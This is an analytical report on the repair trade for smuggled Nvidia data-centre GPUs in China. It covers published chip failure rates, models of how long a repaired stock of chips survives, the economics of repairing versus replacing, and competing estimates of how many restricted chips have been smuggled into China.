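HBM needs repair more often than the other components near a processor might suggest. *RangeGuard* (2026) compares two large fleets and finds about 500 times as many errors per device in an older generation of HBM as in ordinary server memory. Error correction and spare rows handle most of these errors. When they no longer can, the owner must tolerate the faults or replace the entire package.

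### Dead processors and donor parts

A processor can fail while everything around it still works. Nvidia's return policy also covers the processor's built-in cache, a small, fast memory on the same piece of silicon. In the cache's better-protected parts, more than two distinct uncorrectable errors within one bank set a failure flag. The cache can't be replaced separately, so the only repair is to replace the whole package, including its HBM.

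Chinese workshops already move gaming processors to new boards, as Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes. An H100 package is bigger and costs far more to ruin, but the method is the same in principle. A well-equipped shop could plausibly transfer an H100 this way, although no reporter has published an account of it.

Since Nvidia won't supply a package, repairers have to take one from a donor, ideally a module with a burnt or broken board and an undamaged package. Factory rejects, the suspected origin of one of Vinci Chow's A100s, are another possible source. Good packages are probably the scarcest part in the trade, because most scrapped modules have a bad one.

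Smaller parts are much easier to find. Companies other than Nvidia make many of the power components and capacitors, and GamersNexus found whole buildings in Shenzhen where traders sell little else. Ensei says it also gets parts through Chinese supply chains. A shop can strip dead modules for parts specific to Nvidia's boards.

The CMP 170HX, an old cryptocurrency-mining card, could supply power parts for repairing the 40-gigabyte plug-in A100, since the two boards are almost identical. It sold for $400 to $500 on China's second-hand market when niconiconi wrote about it. But its processors would be poor replacements, because Nvidia deliberately slowed them down and limited the card's memory to 8 gigabytes.

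### The load test

After the repair, the shop has to test the module under heavy load in a server. Nvidia's free diagnostic software, DCGM, checks for memory errors, connection problems and low bandwidth. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* uses DCGM's quickest level to check for overheating. The H100s that vineethac wrote about failed at level three, a longer test.

Technicians generally keep the module at full load for hours, because a cracked joint may open only when it is hot. They also fill all eight sockets so that the test covers the links between chips. Lenovo warns that a newly refitted chip may run slowly at first while its thermal material settles, so early slowness doesn't necessarily mean a fault. Passing the test shows that the module works now but is weaker evidence that the repair will last, and Ensei limits its warranty to 90 days.

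### Ten dead modules

Suppose a shop receives ten H100 modules that their owners believe are dead. The mix of faults and the results below are assumptions to show how repair and salvage work together.

| Fault | Modules | Working after repair | What the failures leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware or server | 2 | 2 | |
| Cooling | 1 | 1 | |
| Connector | 1 | 1 | |
| Power circuit | 2 | 1 | A burnt board with a good package |
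| Cracked solder joints | 1 | 1 | |
| Memory | 2 | 0 | Two good boards with bad packages |
| Processor | 1 | 0 | One good board with a bad package |
| Total | 10 | 6 | |

The shop can then move the good package from the burnt board to one of the three good boards, which gives it a seventh working module. The other two good boards can supply connectors and power parts, and the burnt board may supply a few more. The three bad packages are scrap.

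The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the reballing and the package transfer both fail, the shop gets five working modules instead of seven. It also gets five if customers fix the two firmware and server faults themselves and send two more modules with bad memory instead. If the shop really could replace single HBM stacks, it could save both modules with bad memory and reach nine.

### H200s and Blackwell systems

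H200 modules should be about as easy to repair as H100s, except for their memory. Lenovo gives one removal procedure for both, and Ensei accepts both. According to the hosting company Simcentric, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM3e and the H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM3, so a bad H200 package wastes more memory. Donors are probably scarcer for H200s, since they have had less time to fail.

Blackwell chips can do more of their own memory repair. On the third attempt to replace a row in the same bank, the GPU switches to a spare memory channel if it has one, according to Nvidia's return policy. If that fails, it goes on using spare rows. This should keep some chips out of the repair shop for longer. When a stack fails, the shop faces the same obstacle as with an H100, and the stacks have grown more complex. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* found that those in the B300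 have twelve layers of memory on a base die.

Ensei turns away B200s because Nvidia's warranty still covers them. That reason doesn't apply to smuggled B200s, so Chinese shops may have had more reason to learn to repair them. A B200 in an eight-chip server is still a removable module, so a shop can take it out and test it in another server of the same type.

Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each of its boards carries two GPUs and a CPU, all soldered down, so a technician can't unscrew one faulty GPU and replace it. The smallest practical replacement is the whole board, and one bad package can also take a healthy GPU out of use.

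Testing is also harder, because a shop would need a matching tray, a supply of coolant and, to check the links between boards, much of a working rack. A room full of eight-chip servers provides none of these. Independent shops could still replace burnt power parts or damaged connectors on a rack's boards, but they would probably have to return the boards to the customer to find out whether the repair had worked.

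## How often the chips fail and how long repair keeps them running

How much repair prolongs the life of a stock of chips depends on how often the chips fail. Without repair, the stock would hardly shrink if one chip in 200 failed each year, but most of it would be gone within a few years if one in three failed. The lowest published figure is under 1 percent of chips a year, and the highest, from people in the Chinese trade, works out at 20 to 50 percent.

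### Six replacements on Delta

The low figure comes from Delta, the University of Illinois supercomputer. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days because the chips would no longer start, and two of 608 H100s over 146 days because of memory faults.

Dividing these counts by the chips' time in service gives yearly rates of 0.36 percent for the A100s, 0.82 percent for the H100s, and about 0.45 percent for both together. Avellar and Grunewald use the combined figure to argue that US officials could ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips for inspection, since data centers already replace about nine in every 2,000 each year.

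Six replacements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If failures are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the combined rate is about 0.16 to 1 percent a year. For the H100s alone, with only two replacements, it is about 0.1 to 3 percent.

Delta's chips also run under light loads and stay cool. Average utilization was 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s. In an earlier paper on the same machine, Cui and colleagues reported H100 utilization of only 20 percent, with some chips not in use at all. Liquid cooling kept both models at about 40°C on average and always below 50°C. Each H100 shares a module with an Nvidia processor, so it differs slightly from the H100s in eight-chip servers.

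The count excludes Delta's testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators replaced defective hardware. According to the earlier paper, serious memory errors in that period affected six of 848 GPUs (0.7 percent), which the operators probably replaced. That is more than they replace in a normal year. A smuggled chip goes through the same early period in China, where its owner cannot return it to Nvidia if it is defective.

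Errors are far more common than replacements. The A100s had 14,821 serious errors and the H100s had 1,821, which together make nearly 2,800 errors for each chip replaced. Most needed a reset or a reboot, or came from a fault in a user's program, so treating each error as a dead chip would greatly overestimate the failure rate.

On average, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error once in ten years of operation, against once in 32 years for an A100. In eight of the 24 H100 cases, the chip also failed to replace the bad memory row with a spare. Cui and colleagues mainly blame the H100's larger memory, which has 2.4 times the capacity of the A100's but the same limit of 512 row replacements. If the error rate per gigabyte stayed the same, an H200 would have an uncorrectable error about every seven years.

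Bauer, Bode and colleagues (2025) examined the memory errors of 10,693 A100s on the Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter supercomputers. Their logs cover almost six times as many GPU-hours as the Delta paper, but memory errors are a poor guide to how many A100s need replacing. Delta's A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors, and the four chips that the operators replaced had failed for a different reason.

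### Meta's 54 days of training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, has the best evidence on how often H100s fail under heavy load. Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

Those 220 faults equal 1.3 percent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year if the rate stayed the same. This estimate counts every fault as a broken chip, but an interruption only shows that training stopped. Some of the GPUs probably worked again after a reset, as most did on Delta, and Meta did not publish how many it had to replace.

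So 9 percent is more likely too high than too low as a replacement rate for chips like Meta's. The true rate could still be higher, because technicians may also have found and removed bad chips during planned maintenance, without an unexpected interruption.

IBM has reported hardware failures of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, but it is unclear whether this refers to servers or individual GPUs. If it refers to servers with eight GPUs, and every failure was a single broken GPU, between 3 and 7.5 percent of GPUs would fail each year. The real share would be lower, because servers also fail through their power supplies, network cards and other parts. If the figure refers to individual GPUs, the yearly rate would be 24 to 60 percent. It more likely refers to servers, since operators normally take whole servers out of service, but this is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

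### "Two to five years"

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on workload and maintenance, BNN Bloomberg reported. The sources also said failure rates were rising because some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years.

If two to five years is the average time to a failure, the yearly rate is between 20 and 50 percent, with a midpoint of 35 percent. The sources may instead have meant that chips rarely fail in their first two years and nearly all fail by the fifth, whereas at a constant rate of 35 percent, half would fail within two years.

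The estimate also isn't based on a sample of chips in use. Repairers see the chips that broke, so the average age of those chips doesn't show how many others of the same age are still running. No one could have seen an H100 last five years by July 2025, because the model was less than three years old. The five-year upper end must therefore come from A100s and older GPUs, or from guesswork.

The failure rates implied by the Reuters story can't be right for fairly new H100s in a well-run data center. At 35 percent a year, about 850 of Meta's 16,384 H100s would have failed in the 54 days its log covers, twice the number of unexpected interruptions it recorded from all causes, including software bugs. Even at 20 percent, about 485 would have failed, still more than the total number of interruptions. The rates could be right for older chips or those kept in hot rooms with poor maintenance.

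### Why the figures differ so much

| Evidence | What it counts | Chips | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, A100s | Replacements | 448 over 895 days | 0.36% |
| Cui and colleagues, H100s | Replacements | 608 over 146 days | 0.82% |
| Meta's Llama 3 paper | Interruptions caused by GPUs or their memory | 16,384 over 54 days | About 9% |
| IBM | Hardware failures | Unit unclear | At most 3–7.5% if per server; 24–60% if per GPU |
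| Reuters' sources | Time before a repair | No sample | 20–50% |

Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. Meta counts a fault when a GPU stops a training run, even if the GPU works again after a reset, but Delta's count of replacements would not include it. A blocked fan or a firmware problem could count as a repair in Shenzhen, while a university technician would fix it without replacing the GPU.

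The rest of the difference comes from the chips themselves and how they were treated. Delta's operators had already removed the faulty units and ran the remainder at about half load. Meta ran its H100s under heavy load when the model had been on sale for less than two years. The chips in China that Reuters described had run for years, sometimes after a rough journey in a smuggler's luggage or through several warehouses.

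For a heavily used H100 in China, Delta's rate is probably too low and 35 percent is probably too high. Meta's rate of about 9 percent is a reasonable working figure for the first few years. It could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and none of these sources measured failures among smuggled chips.

### How long a repaired stock lasts

A simple formula shows what repair does to a stock that receives no new chips. Let f be the yearly failure rate and s the share of failures that repairers fix. In any short period, the number of chips that fail is proportional to f, and repairers return the share s to service. The stock therefore shrinks at the rate f(1 − s), and after t years:

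share still working = exp(−f(1 − s)t)

Here exp is the exponential function. The formula assumes that f stays constant, that repairs take no time, and that a repaired chip is as reliable as one that has never failed. Strictly, f is the average number of failures per working chip per year, so a rate of 35 percent means about 30 of 100 chips fail at least once in the first year.

The results after five years are:

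| Yearly failure rate | No repair | 60% of failures repaired | 80% of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% (Delta) | 98% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 9% (Meta) | 64% | 84% | 91% |
| 35% (Reuters' sources, midpoint) | 17% | 50% | 70% |

At Delta's failure rate, repair hardly matters because almost all the chips would still be working without it. At Meta's rate, a country that started with 100,000 chips would have 64,000 left without repair and 91,000 if repairers fixed four failures in five. At a 35 percent failure rate, the country would lose most of its chips without repair but keep most of them with it.

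High failure rates also give repairers a lot of repeat business. At an annual failure rate of 35 percent, with 80 percent of failures repaired, 100 chips would fail about 148 times in five years. Repairers would fix 118 of those failures, and 30 chips would be scrapped. At a 9 percent failure rate, there would be about 43 failures and 34 repairs.

### How many failures can shops fix?

Nobody has published a value for s, so both 60 and 80 percent are assumptions. The previous section's example of seven working modules out of ten also depended on an invented mix of faults.

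The little real evidence suggests that an 80 percent repair rate is optimistic for H100s. About a third of the 220 faults at Meta were in the high-bandwidth memory, which independent shops probably can't replace. If all the memory faults had been permanent and the shops had fixed everything else, they would have repaired 67 percent of the chips. The true figure could be higher, because a chip can often recover from a memory fault without going to a shop. Both H100s that Delta's operators replaced had memory faults, so a Shenzhen shop might have repaired neither, though two chips are too few to base a rate on.

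A lower repair success rate reduces the surviving stock only modestly if failures are fairly rare. At a 9 percent failure rate, cutting the success rate from 80 to 60 percent lowers the share of chips surviving after five years from 91 to 84 percent. At a 35 percent failure rate, the same cut lowers the surviving stock by a fifth of the original stock.

Repaired chips may also break sooner than chips that have never failed. Suppose that untouched chips fail at 35 percent a year, repaired ones fail at twice that rate, and shops fix 80 percent of failures in both groups. After five years, 60 percent of the chips would still work, compared with 70 percent if repaired chips failed no more often than untouched ones. Results could be worse at a shop that only remelts cracked solder without fixing what caused the cracks.

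### What happens when chips wear out

The formula gives unrealistic results over long periods. At a failure rate of 9 percent with 80 percent repaired, half the stock would still be working after 38 years. Long before then, solder will crack, power parts will age and chips will run out of spare memory rows, so f must eventually rise.

Engineers often describe failure rates over time with a "bathtub" curve: many failures at first, then few, then more again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues followed Delta's A100s for two and a half years. They saw the initial drop, after which the error rate fluctuated with no clear trend. That fits poorly with the idea that GPUs start to wear out after two years, at least under Delta's light load. There is only the word of Reuters' sources on whether an A100 that has run at full power since 2021 is now wearing out.

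If failure rates rise over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces f × t in the formula. For illustration, rates of 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 percent over five years add up to 120 percent. After those five years, 30 percent of the chips would survive without repair, and 79 percent would survive if 80 percent of failures were repaired. Two more years at 50 percent would reduce those shares to 11 and 64 percent.

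Even then the repaired stock lasts surprisingly well, but only because s is assumed to stay the same. In practice s would probably fall as chips aged, because more of the failures would be in the package itself, and each good package taken from a scrapped module can be used only once. Repair can plausibly keep most of a stock of H100s running for five years, but there is no evidence yet that it could do so for ten.

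### Repair or replace

An owner with a dead chip doesn't need to know the failure rate of the whole fleet. They need to compare the repair fee with the value of a working chip. If the shop charges whether or not it succeeds, a repair is worth trying when:

fee < chance of success × value of the repaired chip

Repairing an expensive chip easily passes this test. An H200 costs about 750,000 yuan in mainland China, including its share of the server, while the larger Shenzhen firm charged at most 20,000 yuan per repair in 2025. Even if a repaired H200 were worth only half as much as other H200s, a 6 percent chance of success would justify the fee. A single module should cost less than an eighth of a server, and fees may have risen since 2025, but neither would change this conclusion.

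The choice between repair and replacement is closer for old A100s, and the price rise of 2026 made repair more attractive. A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June, but James does not say how many chips each one held. If each held eight, one chip and its share of the server cost about $10,000, and a repair at $1,400 to $2,800 cost between 14 and 27 percent of that. Before the rise, the same repair would have cost 41 to 82 percent of the replacement price.

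Before the price rise, it made sense for many owners to buy another A100 instead of paying for an uncertain repair. Now a repairer who succeeds half the time is good value unless the chip soon fails again. If the servers held only four chips, repair was already attractive before the rise and is more so now. Quoted prices also vary a lot. Vinci Chow's figure of almost $20,000 for one A100 in 2025 is far more than one-eighth of the earlier price for an eight-chip server.

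Prices at the top of the market rose even faster. A server with eight B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, by April 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The same server cost about $550,000 in the United States. Reuters' sources attributed the rise to tighter enforcement, including the March prosecution of a Super Micro co-founder, which frightened gray-market traders.

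*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which relays the South China Morning Post, gives a quoted price of $3 million in early December, but a Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been out of stock. Buyers who wanted something immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. Few people may therefore have paid the highest quoted prices.

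At the smaller Shenzhen firm's rate of 10 percent of the original price, repairing a B300 would cost about $6,900, based on US prices. That is less than 2 percent of the price per chip that Chinese sellers were quoting in December, so an owner could pay for dozens of failed attempts before a replacement became cheaper. With B300s out of stock, repair may also be the only way to get a working one soon.

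The shortage also raises the value of old chips. A buyer who can't find a B300 bids for an H100, which gives the owner of a broken H100 more reason to repair it. Many chips that would have been scrapped in 2024 are probably worth fixing now, so s may have risen even if repairers' skills haven't improved.

### Is running without Nvidia a "nonstarter"?

Nvidia based its "nonstarter" remark to Reuters on the claim that only it and its authorized partners can provide the service customers need. It also told the Financial Times that data centers need service, which it provides only for authorized products, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. In April 2026 it called diversion "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex, The Standard reported.

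A rough calculation shows how repair can lower the cost of chip failures. Suppose an owner wants to keep the same number of chips running for three years, the usual length of Nvidia's warranty, and has to pay for every failure. Without repair, each failure costs the price of a new chip. If a repair costs 10 percent of that price and works 80 percent of the time, the average failure costs 30 percent of the price, because the owner always pays the repair fee and has a one-in-five chance of also having to buy a new chip.

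| Yearly failure rate | Cost of failures over three years, no repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 1% of the purchase price | Less than 1% |
| 9% | 27% | 8% |
| 35% | 105% | 32% |

Apart from downtime, these costs are what an owner loses by having no warranty. They are modest at the two lower rates, and even at 35 percent, repair reduces the loss to about a third of the purchase price. In April, buyers of B300s in China were already paying about 80 percent more than Americans, and by November sellers were asking several times the American price. People who pay such a premium for a chip without a warranty evidently expect to earn it back.

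"Nonstarter" is too strong a word for an activity that customers have paid for over several years. But high prices don't prove that the owners are right or that the chips are easy to run. Buyers may accept poor reliability because they have no better option, and some will lose money.

Nvidia has a stronger case on downtime. One failed module can stop a server even if the other seven work, and a repair shop needs time to diagnose the fault, find parts and test the repair. In April a B300 server rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, two weeks out of service would cost the owner nearly 90,000 yuan in rent, over four times the larger Shenzhen firm's top repair fee in 2025. An owner with a spare module could avoid most of that loss, but would have to buy the spare at Chinese prices.

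Large training runs make this worse, because one failure can stop thousands of chips. Even with normal support from Nvidia, Delta loses nine or ten minutes per server per day to failures. Cui and colleagues estimate that to keep a job running 99.9 percent of the time, an operator would need 5 percent more GPUs than the job itself uses. In their earlier simulation of a month-long job on 800 GPUs, the necessary reserve rose from 5 to 20 percent when recovery from each failure took 40 minutes instead of five. An operator without Nvidia's help may well recover more slowly, and each reserve chip costs far more in China than in the United States.

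A failed chip disrupts inference less than training. A company that answers users' questions with 100 separate servers loses about 1 percent of its capacity when one fails. The Standard attributes the demand for B300s largely to Chinese companies that want to run models for customers, so much of the smuggled stock may be used for inference.

The claim about complexity is most convincing for rack-sized systems such as the GB200 NVL72, which independent shops would struggle to test. It is much less convincing for an eight-chip H100 server, because a technician can take one apart using Lenovo's manual and test it with Nvidia's free software.

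### When an old chip is no longer worth running

Owners also retire chips that still work. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites a claim that a B100, an early Blackwell chip, draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A data center that can't get more electricity would then do better to replace its A100s with B100s, even if the A100s could run for many more years.

This argument is weaker in China, where buyers find chips harder to get than electricity. An A100 module draws up to 400 watts, or about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity for five A100s would cost about 10,500 yuan a year before cooling, compared with about 4,200 yuan for the one B100 that could replace them. Replacing them would save around 6,300 yuan, or $900, a year, while sellers were asking about $375,000 per chip for B300s in December.

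At those prices, the savings on electricity would never cover the price of the new chip. A100s also need more space and staff, and splitting work over more GPUs is difficult, but these drawbacks would have to be very large to justify scrapping the chips. An owner in Texas who can buy Blackwell chips at list price might reasonably discard an A100 that an owner in Shenzhen would pay to repair.

Two changes could reverse this. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to 方, and better domestic chips would lower the value of old Nvidia ones. President Trump has said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China within two or three years, once a newer generation is available. Either change would make replacements cheaper, and owners would begin to scrap A100s that repairers could still fix.

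## What repair counts say about the size of the smuggled stock

Reuters took the boom in repairs as a sign of large-scale smuggling. BNN Bloomberg reported that the repair trade's rapid growth since late 2024 "supports the view" that smugglers have brought a significant number of Nvidia chips into China. Someone who knows how many chips the shops repair and how often chips fail can estimate how many are in use. But the calculation needs four inputs, and nobody has measured any of them well.

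### From repair jobs to a stock

Suppose smugglers have brought in a stock of chips that still work, and that these fail at a yearly rate f. Multiplying the stock by f gives the number of failures in a year. Only some of those chips go to independent shops, so let g be the share that do. The shops also repair chips that entered China lawfully. If they do R jobs a year in total, and a share q of the jobs are on smuggled chips, then R × q must equal stock × f × g. Rearranged, that gives:

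stock = R × q / (f × g)

The simplest version sets q and g to 1, which assumes that every repaired chip was smuggled and every failed chip reaches a repair shop. The two firms that Reuters interviewed could together repair at most 8,400 chips a year, and a dozen firms as large as the bigger one could repair 72,000. At the working failure rate of 9 percent a year, 8,400 repairs imply a stock of about 93,000 chips, and 72,000 repairs imply 800,000.

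Other failure rates give very different answers:

| Yearly failure rate | Stock if R = 8,400 | Stock if R = 72,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% (Delta) | 1.9 million | 16 million |
| 9% (Meta) | 93,000 | 800,000 |
| 35% (Reuters' sources, midpoint) | 24,000 | 206,000 |
| 50% (Reuters' sources, upper end) | 17,000 | 144,000 |

The largest figure in the table is more than 900 times the smallest, and it is too high to be possible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI figure that leading chip designers had produced computing power equal to about 20 million H100s for the whole world. The largest figure would require smugglers to have taken most of that to China, which they did not.

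Even the figure of 1.9 million looks too high. So if the two Shenzhen firms are as busy as they suggested, then probably either the chips they see fail more often than Delta's did, or many of their jobs are on lawful chips or on small faults that Delta's operators would not have counted as replacements.

### Errors in the repair count

The figures for R are capacities, so if all the shops were half full, every stock in the table would halve.

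Some jobs, such as a second attempt at fixing the same fault or building a card from factory rejects, raise R without any additional chip having failed. But a chip that breaks in March and again in October should count twice, because f includes repeat failures. R and f need to cover the same events, so if a shop counts fan repairs, f should include broken fans.

Many broken chips in China were lawful imports. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 435,000 older chips (198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s) and later nearly 1.5 million H20s. Epoch AI's central estimates are that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. If half of the 2025 chips had arrived by the middle of that year, smugglers had brought in perhaps 310,000 by then. If all these chips failed equally often and their owners used the same repair shops, 14 percent of jobs would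 be on smuggled chips. Without the H20s, which were newer and mostly within the usual warranty period, the share would be 42 percent.

Both Shenzhen firms said they mainly repair H100s, which suggests that smuggled chips make up a higher share of repairs, probably over half. But an H800 is an H100 with slower connections to other chips, and repairers might loosely call both H100s. Some of the "H100s" could therefore be lawful imports.

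Every correction so far has lowered the estimate. Accounting for failed chips that never reach an independent shop raises it, and this could matter more than the other corrections. If only one failed chip in four goes to such a shop, the stock is four times as large as the simple estimate.

Whether an owner needs an outside repair shop depends partly on how many chips it has. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, according to Epoch AI. If 9 percent of chips fail each year, an owner of 300 has about 27 failures a year, which is expensive but too few to justify hiring a specialist. An owner of 20,000 has 1,800 and could run its own workshop, keep spares and strip dead modules for parts. Small shops would then see very few chips from the largest smuggled fleets. Other failures never reach these shops because a dealer swaps the card, or the owner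 puts up with the fault or throws the chip away.

The age of the chips also affects the estimate. Most of the smuggled stock in mid-2025 had arrived within the previous 18 months. If the 169,000 chips from 2024 failed at 9 percent a year and the 140,000 newer ones at only 3 percent, the shops would get about 19,400 jobs a year. Applying a 9 percent rate to all the chips would then give a stock of 216,000 instead of the actual 309,000. New chips might instead fail more often, because of early defects or rough handling on the way to China. If they failed at 18 percent a year, the same calculation would give 449,000.

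Repair counts probably also miss most of the newest chips. No published account describes a Chinese shop repairing a B200, but Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips made up roughly half of what smugglers brought in during 2025. That would be about 140,000 chips, many of them too new to have failed. A B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so an estimate that leaves out Blackwells understates total computing power even more than it understates the number of chips.

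The table below shows the formula's results when all four inputs have values that are at least defensible. Each column assumes that the shops are working at half capacity. The capacities are those calculated earlier for ten unknown firms that can each repair 20, 200 or 500 chips a month.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs a year (R) | 5,400 | 16,200 | 34,200 |
| Share on smuggled chips (q) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
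| Yearly failure rate (f) | 27% | 9% | 3% |
| Share of failures that reach a shop (g) | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Smuggled stock | 12,500 | 315,000 | 5.1 million |

The middle result is very close to the 310,000 chips derived from Epoch AI's figures for mid-2025, but this is luck. No evidence favors 40 percent for g, and an equally defensible value of 20 percent would double the result to 630,000.

### Estimates that do not use repair data

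Other researchers have estimated the smuggled stock from sales, court cases and trade records. Their ranges are also wide, but much narrower than the range based on repair counts.

#### Counting sellers

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. The 90 percent interval runs from about 17,500 to 780,000, according to ChinaTalk. Several later estimates build on the CNAS figure.

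CNAS modeled two routes. In the one it considered more likely, many small sellers buy chips through shell companies. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips and confirmed that 25 of them were distributors. CNAS assumed the true number was between 38 and 150 and that each seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year, not far from the published median.

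In the other route, between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and send 40 to 99 percent of them to China. CNAS assumed that each company would have to keep some of its chips, partly because an exporter might become suspicious if a customer never asked for maintenance. It gave a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using both routes.

The sales volume per seller is the weakest part of the model. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, which CNAS used as the bottom of its range. With 75 sellers, that would be about 15,000 chips. CNAS had good reason to go higher, because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but most of the 140,000 comes from a judgment about how common such orders are. In October 2023, the same researchers had estimated that a concerted smuggling effort would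 have an even chance of bringing in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later median was 11 times as high.

CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. CNAS estimated from this that sellers had around 100,000 chips in stock in December 2024, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips.

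#### Adding 2025

ChinaTalk reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by adding CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 to the median of a simulation for 2025, which was 312,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's chips as one H100, but Epoch AI converts them to only 103,000 H100-equivalents because CNAS assumed that about a third were the weaker A100.

The ends of ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for the total, 193,500 and 1,345,000, equal the sums of the two years' lower ends and upper ends. That makes the range too wide, unless the errors in both years run in the same direction. The 2025 median is also sensitive to individual cases. It was 240,000 until US prosecutors brought the Super Micro case in March 2026, which raised it by 30 percent.

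#### Combining court cases and resale reports

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most thorough. It derives the same quantity in two ways, from chips that leave lawful supply chains and from chips on sale in China.

Epoch AI listed alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies smuggling, account for nearly 90 percent of that computing power. Epoch AI then lowered the figure to account for allegations that might be wrong and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

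Epoch AI counts between half and all of the alleged Super Micro diversion, and between none and all of the chips missing from Megaspeed. The rough midpoints of these ranges give a total of about 190,000 H100-equivalents across all the cases. Epoch AI also discounts for inaccurate reporting, and its median accuracy of 80 percent cuts this to 152,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation has a lower median of 530,000.

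The result depends mostly on the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI chose its median of 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its main text allows for 10 to 80 percent. In the rough calculation, 10 percent gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 80 percent gives 190,000. These figures are close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for this side, 1.6 million and 180,000, so nearly all the uncertainty could come from this assumption.

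For the second side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold, as CNAS had done. It allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose. It also added some chips for buyers who import without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

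Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the court cases and investigations. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because many of the chips are more powerful than an H100, this equals about 466,000 chips, with an interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Repair counts should be compared with the number of chips, since repair shops handle individual chips.

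| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000, as converted by Epoch AI |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000, as converted by Epoch AI | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |

The three estimates share sources, so their fairly close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's model of sellers, and all three rely on many of the same news investigations. If the reporters misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

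#### Counting documents and trade gaps

Counts of individual purchases are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutions acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain around 450 chips.

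Together that is roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate. The two results don't conflict, because C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume. Sellers often hide the chips in large orders for other products. A restricted chip in a contract also may not have been smuggled. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists four A100s bought by a state-owned telecommunications institute and a university tender for two A800s, but both models were once legal to sell in China.

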